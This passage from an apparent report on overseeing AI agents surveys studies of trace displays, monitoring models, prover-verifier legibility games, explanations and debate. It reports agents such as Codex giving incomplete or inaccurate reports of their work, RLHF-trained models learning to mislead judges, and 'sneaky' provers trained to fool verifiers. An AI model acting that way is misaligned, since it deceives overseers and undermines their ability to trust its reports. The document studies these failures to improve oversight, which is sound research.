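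Accuracy rose from 73% with the old design to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 (an effect of 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94). The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the two additional correct verdicts were on right answers, which people using the old design had sometimes rejected. A study would need roughly 1,700 independent verdicts on each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 73% to 77%.

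When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. This effect (0.85) is the largest in the study and the only one of nine whose interval (0.01 to 1.88) excludes zero. It barely does, and such a result is more likely to occur by chance when there are nine comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers filled in the requirements according to the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the job themselves. That probably narrowed the difference in accuracy between the designs, and few people would redo the job in everyday use.

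### Evidence, facts and impressions

HANSEL, a program by Zhang and colleagues, attaches evidence to the agent's answer. A language model reads the question, the answer and the trace, and picks the pages the answer depended on. The program then reopens those pages with the agent's search terms and filters and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one example, an agent that was asked to find the cheapest student flat in Detroit searched in Highland Park instead. A user can see the wrong town in the search box and correct it there.

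HANSEL selected evidence fairly reliably. It found 86% of the pages that human readers had marked as evidence, and the readers had also marked 80% of the pages it chose. Occasionally it tried to highlight something that was not on the page, because the model had treated its own reasoning as part of the page.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 14 people each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of which were wrong, and corrected them if necessary. When they submitted the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with an ordinary display of the answer, source links and trace. They were right 82% of the time with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. But their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without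 it. As in the Microsoft studies, a better display made people faster and more confident, but there was little sign that it helped them catch more errors.

HANSEL also deliberately leaves out abandoned plans and failed attempts. Its user sees what supports the answer but may not learn, for example, that the agent tried to open a cheaper shop's website and gave up. It does make clear when the agent answered from memory, because there are no pages to display.

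*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows an agent's run in several forms, including a timeline, a feed of actions and a list of files. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced and how it had spent its time. With the tool, they answered 93% correctly and took 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with an older display. They became more accurate at finding facts in the trace, but someone can know which file the agent wrote, and when, without knowing that its contents are wrong.

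For a long piece of research, people also need to know which decisions shaped the result. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) displays a run as a tree that starts from the user's goal. The branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with recorded reasons, and link to the papers, experiments and findings that came out of them. In the main study, 14 researchers reviewed runs on their own topics. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and left 170 items each.

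Participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at 6.0 out of 7 with the tree and 3.8 with an ordinary chat window. The chat contained the same rejected options, but people had trouble finding them in the text. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceptions, so the study does not show whether the tree helps anyone catch mistakes. One participant who kept using the tree for a week did catch a mistake. The chat summary had given the impression that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the data.

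| Design | People | Right about whether the work was correct | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements linked to the trace | 12 | 77%, against 73% | Errors found faster, higher confidence when errors were missed |
| HANSEL | 14 | 82%, against 75% | Faster, higher confidence |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Not measured | Faster and more accurate at finding facts |
| Atlas | 14 | Not measured | Higher ratings, lower reported workload |

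### Choices that never reach the report

Suh and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to someone who knew the field. The bakery owner knows too little about payment fees to find a wrong one suspicious.

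Another model could read the trace for her and point out such choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of how well models do this in software work. It has three parts, with 100 cases each. In the first, the researchers removed several rules from the document describing a program, and the monitoring model had to identify the behaviour that the document no longer specified. In the second, they changed five things about how a program behaved without making any of its existing tests fail. For example, a program that counted only exact answers as correct might now also accept similar ones.

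The third part uses real coding sessions in which a user eventually objected to something. The monitoring model reads the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that provoked it. These sessions average 54,000 tokens, and the longest has over 320,000.

On the real sessions, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision. Sun and colleagues then grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, so that related events appeared together. This helped most of the models, but the best score was only 0.52. When they examined the failures of three models, they found that the supplied text always contained the necessary events, but the models did not recognise what mattered to the user. The eight did not include the strongest models available that autumn, so these scores are not the limit of what AI can do.

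A monitoring model can also raise too many alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three of the models 50 sessions with a choice worth reporting and 50 without one. Even with the grouped record, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a choice and 84% of those without. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. If one session in ten contained such a choice, about 27% of GLM-5.3's warnings would be justified, but only 11% of Luna's. If eight out of nine warnings were groundless, an owner would soon stop reading them.

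### What a useful report contains

The failures in these studies suggest what the agent should have reported. In the aquarium example, participants needed to know that the agent had estimated a price and assumed where the family lived. Assumptions like these show an overseer where her instructions were incomplete. Ideally, the agent tells her about the important ones before acting on them.

Sun and colleagues give an example of why the timing matters. They asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to choose the best setting for a program that sorts cases into two groups, without specifying what "best" meant. With one setting, the program was right 70% of the time and found every case it was looking for, while with the other it was right 80% of the time but found only a third of them. Codex chose the second and mentioned its assumption in the final report. When the researchers added a required review,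 Codex asked the user before choosing.

A report should also list the options the agent rejected and why. Eight of the 14 researchers in the Atlas study treated the rejected and postponed directions as possibilities to return to. The report should include what the agent looked for and did not find, without presenting those things as settled. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service had passed its checks, but the checks had reused a stored reply and Codex had never contacted the service.

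Departures from the instructions are harder to report fully because the agent may not realise how much they matter. Codex was comparing a new search method with an old one when an error forced it to run the new one differently. It reported the change and said it had used the same settings, but did not notice that the random numbers were no longer the same for each problem, which meant the comparison was not like for like.

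Finally, each claim needs a link to its evidence. In another case, Codex reported that adding training examples had raised a program's score from 86 to 90 out of 120. Eight of the 80 added examples were altered copies of test examples, so the program had in effect seen some of the test. A link to the source of the added examples could have revealed this, but a link to the score alone would not have.

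A report on the bakery's payment company might include the following:

| Part of the report | Example | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | An average order is £25, as it was in December | Point out that December orders are unusually large |
| Rejected option | A third company, because it requires a two-year contract | Say that she would accept two years |
| Sought but not found | The new company's refund fee, estimated at £1 | Ring the company |
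| Departure from instructions | One month of sales instead of the year she asked for, because a file would not open | Send the file again |
| Evidence | A link from each fee to the page that lists it | Open the page and compare |

She can act on every line without understanding how card payments work. But the list could become as long as the trace if the agent included every small choice, so the items that would change the recommendation most should come first. If the shop makes 300 refunds a year, a fee of £3 instead of £1 would reduce the saving from £900 to £300, so the missing fee belongs near the top.

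A short list of assumptions can also leave users uneasy. In the third Microsoft study, two participants worried that an overview with few or no assumptions had missed something. Another said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

### Who writes the report

The agent has the fullest access to what it did, but it can't report a problem it didn't notice. Sun and colleagues ran five research jobs with Codex, and in four of them Codex's ordinary final report left out the main problem. In one of those four, Codex recommended one of two training methods after trying 167 configurations of that method and only one of the other. It reported the size of the search but did not warn that the comparison was unfair.

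With the required review, Codex found and disclosed the problem in all five jobs. The review made it look at the underlying code and data before reporting, instead of relying on summaries and passed tests. This is encouraging because the agent was the same in both conditions. But the researchers built the jobs around known failures and ran each only once per condition, so the result doesn't show how often a review would work on problems nobody had anticipated.

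A separate model can do the checking instead. AgentGUI includes a manager model that breaks the task into criteria and uses evidence from the trace and the files to judge whether the agent has met each one. If any are unmet, the manager sends the agent back to work. Zhao and colleagues tried this on small agents that had to produce 15 files from a fictional patient's records. A single audit raised one agent's completion rate from 44% to 78%. But the scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the experiment does not show that the manager can tell good work from bad.

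A second model is of little use if it reads only the agent's account, because it would repeat the agent's mistakes in its own words, much as the green ticks did. It needs the files, web pages and logs themselves. Even then, its agreement with the agent adds little if both tend to miss the same errors, as in Goldman's proof.

An investigating assistant answers a person's questions about many records at once. The owner might ask it, "In which jobs this year did the agent guess a price it could not find?" She couldn't search a year of traces herself, but she can easily check a passage that the assistant brings her. If the assistant finds nothing, she can't tell whether the agent never guessed a price or the assistant missed the guesses. Someone could test the assistant by adding ten known guesses to old traces and counting how many it finds.

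Such an assistant can also lose its value if developers use it in training. An agent rewarded whenever the assistant finds no fault may learn to leave records that don't reveal its faults, rather than to do better work.

### When the reasoning does not show

Many traces include the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This text is often the only evidence in the record of why the agent chose one option over another. It was never guaranteed to reflect how the model reached its decision, and it is becoming less useful.

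The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, studied this loss in two 2026 reports. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to map how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. A reasoning trace that shows no problems is therefore weaker evidence that there were none. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

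Logs of actions don't depend on the agent's willingness to explain itself, as long as the surrounding software writes them and the agent can't change them. If the agent reports that it compared refund fees at both payment companies, the bakery owner can check whether it ever opened the page that lists the new company's fees. The log is less helpful for the third company. It shows that the agent visited the company's website and then moved on, but it would look the same whether the agent had ruled the company out because of its contract or had forgotten about it. She can check that the contract lasts two years, but this confirms only that the stated reason would have been a good one, not that the agent acted on it.

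## Training a system to give answers that a weaker reader can check

Developers can also train the system to write answers that are easier to judge. Rewarding the answers that people approve of may not achieve this, because approval also rises when wrong answers become more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. The researchers trained two small models. One answered questions about the QuALITY stories from the first sandwiching experiments, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. A reward model trained to predict people's judgments scored the first model's answers. One version of it had learned from judgments of similar arguments, and another from people's general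 preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged answers to 250 questions and 250 programming problems without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. The 35 hired readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program.

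| | Wrong answers that people accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programs | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward. In the first row, people did worse than chance after training. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so people were not putting in less effort.

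The untrained model's arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Its programs also became more tangled, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

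### What the reward could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of being right. The software cut each story from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original training, the question-answering model picked the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

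They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, so the table's figures for human judges have been neither confirmed nor refuted. Wen and colleagues argued, in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, that cutting long texts is common where computing power is scarce. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

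The experiment is therefore poor evidence about training with rewards from someone who can check the facts. It is more relevant to an overseer who can't, such as the bakery owner rating reports on her website's security.

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that rewarding approval in training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In one of its tests, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements also became more common.

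### Completeness and soundness

An answer is legible to a reader if that reader can tell whether it is correct. A proof that is legible to a mathematician may not be legible to the bakery owner. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) defines legibility through two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover it does not trust.

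A verifier is complete if it accepts correct answers and sound if it rejects wrong ones, even those written to persuade. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier can be complete by accepting every answer or sound by rejecting every answer. Soundness got worse in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Let x be a problem, h(x) the helpful prover's solution, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance. Kirchner and colleagues require the following:

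Completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every x and every wrong solution z that a prover of the same kind could write, v(x, z) = 0

Neither condition requires a solution to show how the model found its answer. A model could reach an answer by a method nobody can follow and then write a short proof that anyone can check.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

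Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a prover-verifier game to train a model towards both conditions. The problems were school mathematics questions with known numerical answers. The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was a small one whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power.

In each round, the verifier first trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, learning to give the correct ones higher scores. The prover then practises two roles, which it receives as instructions. In both, it earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. A new verifier trains on these solutions in the next round, so the old tricks stop working and the prover has to find new ones.

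To calculate the reward, the software takes several of the prover's solutions to one problem and subtracts their average score from each solution's score. If the result is zero or less, the reward is −1. If the result is positive, the solution gets that amount as its reward when it suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful role, wrong for the sneaky one) and the negative of that amount when it doesn't. Suppose four solutions score 3, 1, 0 and −4, which average zero, and the first is correct and the second is wrong. Those two get 3 and −1 in the helpful role, and −3 and 1 in the sneaky role. The other two get −1 in either role.

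OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions to one problem changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic was now right, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake.

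The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with sneaky provers that they trained separately, using three different rewards. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by computing power, then after the initial round none of these attacks worked within 8,000 training steps. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round four.

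When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and resulted in gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either result. But if a verifier can be too weak for the game to work, some human overseers may be too weak as well.

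### Why an equilibrium would be enough

The game can be treated as one where the verifier must announce its rule for judging solutions, and the prover then plays each role as well as it can. The game is at equilibrium when neither could do better by changing its strategy.

If the verifier's rule accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would submit it and the verifier would be penalized, so the verifier should have announced a better rule. The verifier would also be penalized for rejecting a correct solution from the helpful prover. And if the helpful prover's solution were wrong, it could get a higher reward by writing a correct one. The game can reach equilibrium only when the helpful prover is always right and the verifier accepts its solutions and rejects all wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness both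 hold.

The proof assumes that the prover can write any solution and always finds its best reply, and that a verifier rule that makes no mistakes exists. Real models can follow only some of the possible strategies, and their output is partly random. Training may also stop when neither side finds an improvement, even though one exists. A small verifier may be unable to implement a flawless rule at all.

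The theory was also an imperfect guide to training, since a reward closer to the theorem's conditions worked worse than the one described above. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. In practice, calling a verifier "sound" means that it has resisted the attacks the researchers tried.

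### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model and never learned whether their judgments were right. The researchers discarded the results of four people who did no better than chance, and they collected 15,983 judgments.

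For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues had trained the same model for correct final answers alone. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking ones the model wrote after less training.

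Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were only about as legible as the model's had been before any of this training, but many more of them were correct.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Only an earlier pilot study, with ten people and one minute per solution, tested whether people could catch the sneaky prover. Their accuracy fell over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the decline was real, people were becoming easier to fool while the small verifier was becoming harder to fool. The experiments therefore support completeness for human readers much better than soundness.

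The game also lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved roughly 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. This loss is called the legibility tax. An overseer might still prefer the helpful prover. If she could judge every legible solution correctly, 100 problems would give her 60 right answers and 40 that she knew to reject. The other model would give her 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones that she might not be able to pick out.

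### Solving first and translating afterwards

The legibility tax may arise because the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its proof. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two, which Kim and Lee did in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They first train one model, the solver, only to be correct. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's working to make it easier to check without changing the answer.

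The translator learns through a similar game. In its faithful role, it has to convince a small verifier while keeping the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and argues for a different one. Kim and Lee also loosen the definition of completeness, so that the verifier must accept the prover's correct answers but the prover doesn't always have to be right.

The experiment used small models, Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained with Kim and Lee's version of the original game got only 22.3% right.

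The near-perfect match between solver and translator shows that this method avoids the tax, at least on such problems. The 22.3% is less informative because Kim and Lee's version of the original game used different models and a modified reward, and stopped after four rounds. Its prover also had no room to work out the answer before writing the proof, which they suggest could have been another main cause of its poor accuracy.

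Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations, and one of their printed examples gives some reason to doubt it. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives 42 books for yesterday, 126 for today and 168 as the answer, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two figures and answers 126. Kim and Lee present the faithful version as an improvement because it is shorter, but a reader can tell which answer is right only by doing the addition herself.

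### When the solver is wrong

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a translator that keeps the solver's answers has to present those mistakes. In its faithful role, the translator doesn't receive the true answers, so it can't identify the mistakes. If it happened to correct one, it would lose two points for changing the answer.

In Kim and Lee's proof for their game, when the answer is wrong, the faithful translator has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to trick the verifier. This is acceptable in theory because a sound verifier would reject the wrong answer however well the translator argued for it. A human overseer is not guaranteed to reject it.

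The reward used in practice only partly discourages the trick. When the solver is wrong, a translation that convinces the verifier more than average loses points in proportion to how far it exceeds the average, while one that is less convincing than average always loses two points. The software compares four translations at a time and scales their scores, so even the most convincing can lose no more than about 1.7. The translator therefore does better by being slightly more convincing than average, even when the answer is wrong. An overseer would instead want a translation that makes the solver's mistake easy to see.

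Both methods also require the correct answers during training. Without them, the software can't determine whether the prover was helpful or sneaky, and so what to reward. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on other problems, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this. Kosoy raised the same doubt about models trained to explain themselves helpfully.

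### Beyond school mathematics

In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day tested several such games on computer programs. They took correct solutions to programming problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. In one game, the prover always tried to get the program accepted, whether or not it worked, and the verifier could question the prover. This raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. A version with two provers did about as well and had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged every time.

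No people judged the programs. Hammond and Adam-Day also warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill could be used to manipulate people. In the OpenAI experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so anyone who released the helpful prover would be releasing a model that had also practised deception.

In one variation, *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a helpful prover and an adversarial prover select concepts instead of writing solutions, and the verifier classifies the input from those concepts or declines to answer. Another, *Trust but Verify* (2026), skips the training and has one model question a second model about its answer, with no formal guarantee of completeness or soundness.

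The problem persists in newer models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They showed two much weaker models increasingly long portions of each piece and checked whether those models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked second to last in how much its reasoning helped the weaker models.

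More accurate models tended to help weaker models less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also helped the most. Reasoning that helps a weaker model continue is not necessarily easier to check. Helpfulness gave some indication of how well weak models could verify solutions in mathematics and logic, but less in science, where more depends on facts.

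All these games use a model as the verifier, but a human verifier also gets tired and makes careless mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what completeness and soundness require when the verifier is human. Their verifier gives the system a series of small checks, accepts the claim once enough have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails.

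Adding checks makes a reader less likely to accept false claims (better soundness) but also less likely to accept true ones (worse completeness). Suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim. A false claim then has about a 3% chance of passing five checks (0.5^5) and almost no chance of passing 20. But suppose the reader also makes a mistake in one check out of 50, and any mistake on a true claim makes her reject it. She would accept a true claim 90% of the time after five checks (0.98^5) and only 67% of the time after 20.

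Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In an example with assumed error rates, Zhang and colleagues show that five random checks of a long multiplication of two tables of numbers can meet both targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. But each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system answers. Some tasks allow such checks, for example those where a program called a proof assistant can check formal proofs exactly. Asking the system to clarify its argument doesn't count as a check. The calculation also depends on the error rates of human readers, which are still unknown because Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models as readers.

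## Explanations, criticism and debate for a judge who cannot solve the problem

A system can explain its answers even if it wasn't trained to make them easy to check. An explanation helps an overseer if it makes her more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If it makes her more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike, it is persuasive but doesn't help her judge.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. They hired 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, an older model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

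The five groups had 25 members each. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a third saw the answers with a short summary of the trace, and a fourth saw the answers with a one-sided case for them. A second model wrote the one-sided case, under instructions to explain why the answer was correct whether or not it was. The fifth group saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

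Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and its false trust, which is the share of answers people judged correct that were in fact wrong. They also report recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. As half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people rejected, so

Wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

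For people who saw no explanation, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%.

| What people saw | Accuracy | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.9% | 47% |
| One-sided case | 58.3% | 43.9% | 75.0% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 43.6% | 64.6% | 48% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% | 41.9% | 76.0% | 45% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 53% |

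(Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, which would change the last column by up to 1.2 points.)

The one-sided case made people accept many more right answers but reject fewer wrong ones, and the full trace had much the same effect. The two-sided explanation made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. The summary also improved both, but only slightly.

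In Palod and colleagues' results, all four kinds of explanation lowered false trust compared with showing no explanation, although they write that traces and one-sided cases significantly increased it. False trust fell because the explanations did more to increase acceptance of right answers than of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues attribute the higher false trust in the group without explanations to the participants' limited knowledge, but they had assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups presumably knew no more. The results do support a narrower worry, that overseers who read a one-sided case accept more wrong answers.

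Even the advantage of two-sided explanations is uncertain. Palod and colleagues compared the group given these explanations with each of the other four groups on three measures of judgment, and two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant (p < .05). The two-sided group was more accurate than the answer-only group (p = .032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = .017). Neither result is significant if the threshold is divided by four to allow for the four comparisons on each measure.

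Participants also said before seeing each answer whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, which is an overseer's usual position, they judged 47% of the answers correctly without an explanation, 57% with the two-sided explanation and 59% with the full trace. False trust on these problems was also lowest with the full trace.

People called the one-sided case helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 57%. They accepted the answer in 87% of cases when they found a trace helpful and in 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). An overseer who is still unconvinced after reading an explanation should probably take her doubt seriously, even if she can't identify the fault.

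### Explanations the reader can check

Explanations helped much more in one experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They were shown ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, more than the model's own 60%. When the model was wrong, people with explanations were right 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without them.

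On visual puzzles, explanations helped people no more than seeing the AI's answer alone. In one study, 27 people answered a puzzle, saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. In a larger study with 100 people, explanations again did not improve on the answer alone.

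Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of help depends on the task. One likely reason is that a logic question states all its premises in a short text, so a reader can check each sentence of the explanation against them. An engineering-exam problem relies on formulas and methods the reader may never have learned. The LSAT groups had only 20 people each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

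The format of an explanation also affects how well people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a mistake in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct examples. With the most popular format, which stated a plan before carrying it out, they found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and raised a false alarm on 19.2% of the correct examples. Many of the problems were school arithmetic that the participants could have done themselves, so the high success rate is weak evidence of how well a judge who can't solve the problem would do.

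In all three studies, some explanations pleased or reassured people without improving their judgment, although the LSAT explanations that people liked best were also the most useful. The results also suggest that explanations can give only limited help to someone who cannot solve the problem herself. People still accepted 47% of the wrong answers when given two-sided explanations, and they failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes when given the LSAT explanations.

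### From the whole problem to one disputed claim

The reader of a two-sided explanation has to weigh a general case for the answer and a general case against it. In the one example Palod and colleagues print, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result, but doesn't identify any in the actual working. A critic is more useful if it has to say exactly what is wrong and the system can reply.

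Suppose the agent that built the bakery's website tells the owner that no stranger can see her customers' addresses. It gives three reasons: only staff can open the customer list, each customer can see only their own orders, and the backups are encrypted. She can't check these claims by reading the code, so she asks a second system to look for a mistake.

The second system accepts the points about the list and the backups but disputes the one about orders. The agent replies that the order page requires customers to log in. The critic answers that it doesn't require a login when someone opens it from the link in a confirmation email. It adds that these links end in the order number, so anyone could change the number and read another customer's order.

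The owner can now test the critic's claim herself. She opens the link from a test order on a phone where she isn't logged in, and changes its last digit from 1 to 2. If another customer's name and address appear, the critic is right and the site is not safe. If the site blocks access, the critic was wrong about this point, but she still won't know that the site is secure, because the critic may have missed some other fault.

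This works because a false conclusion that follows logically from a list of steps must depend on at least one false step. A capable critic can lead the judge to that step. If the argument is right, every step is true, and the judge should side with the system whichever step the critic attacks.

A good critic can spare the judge the errors that accumulate under decomposition, where she has to check every step. Suppose an argument has 64 steps, and in each round the critic says which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake. After six rounds, one step is left. A judge who is right about any single step 98% of the time then has a 98% chance of reaching the right verdict. If she had to judge all 64 steps herself, she would have only a 27% chance of making no mistakes (0.98^64).

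*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise systems stronger than humans. Two systems argue against each other, a person decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The proposal rests partly on a result from complexity theory. A fast judge who hears a single advocate can decide the problems in NP, because she only has to check a proof. If she hears two perfect debaters, she can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

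Real debaters are not perfect, and in the original proposal the honest one might have needed an impossibly long calculation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes versions of debate in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work, even if its opponent can do exponentially more.

Software can also locate a disagreement without a live debate. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) merge reasoning traces from several models into one diagram that shows how many traces contain each step. On one tax question, twelve traces split six to six. Both groups started from the same facts, but the reasoning for the wrong answer included a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217. Someone who knows no tax law can check that multiplication on a calculator and get $9,300.76.

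Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 people to find the main step behind the majority's answer and the point where two answers diverged. They were about as accurate with diagrams (82%) as with debate transcripts (79%), but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with diagrams and 4.4 with transcripts. The researchers didn't test whether people could then tell which side was right.

### Experiments with human judges

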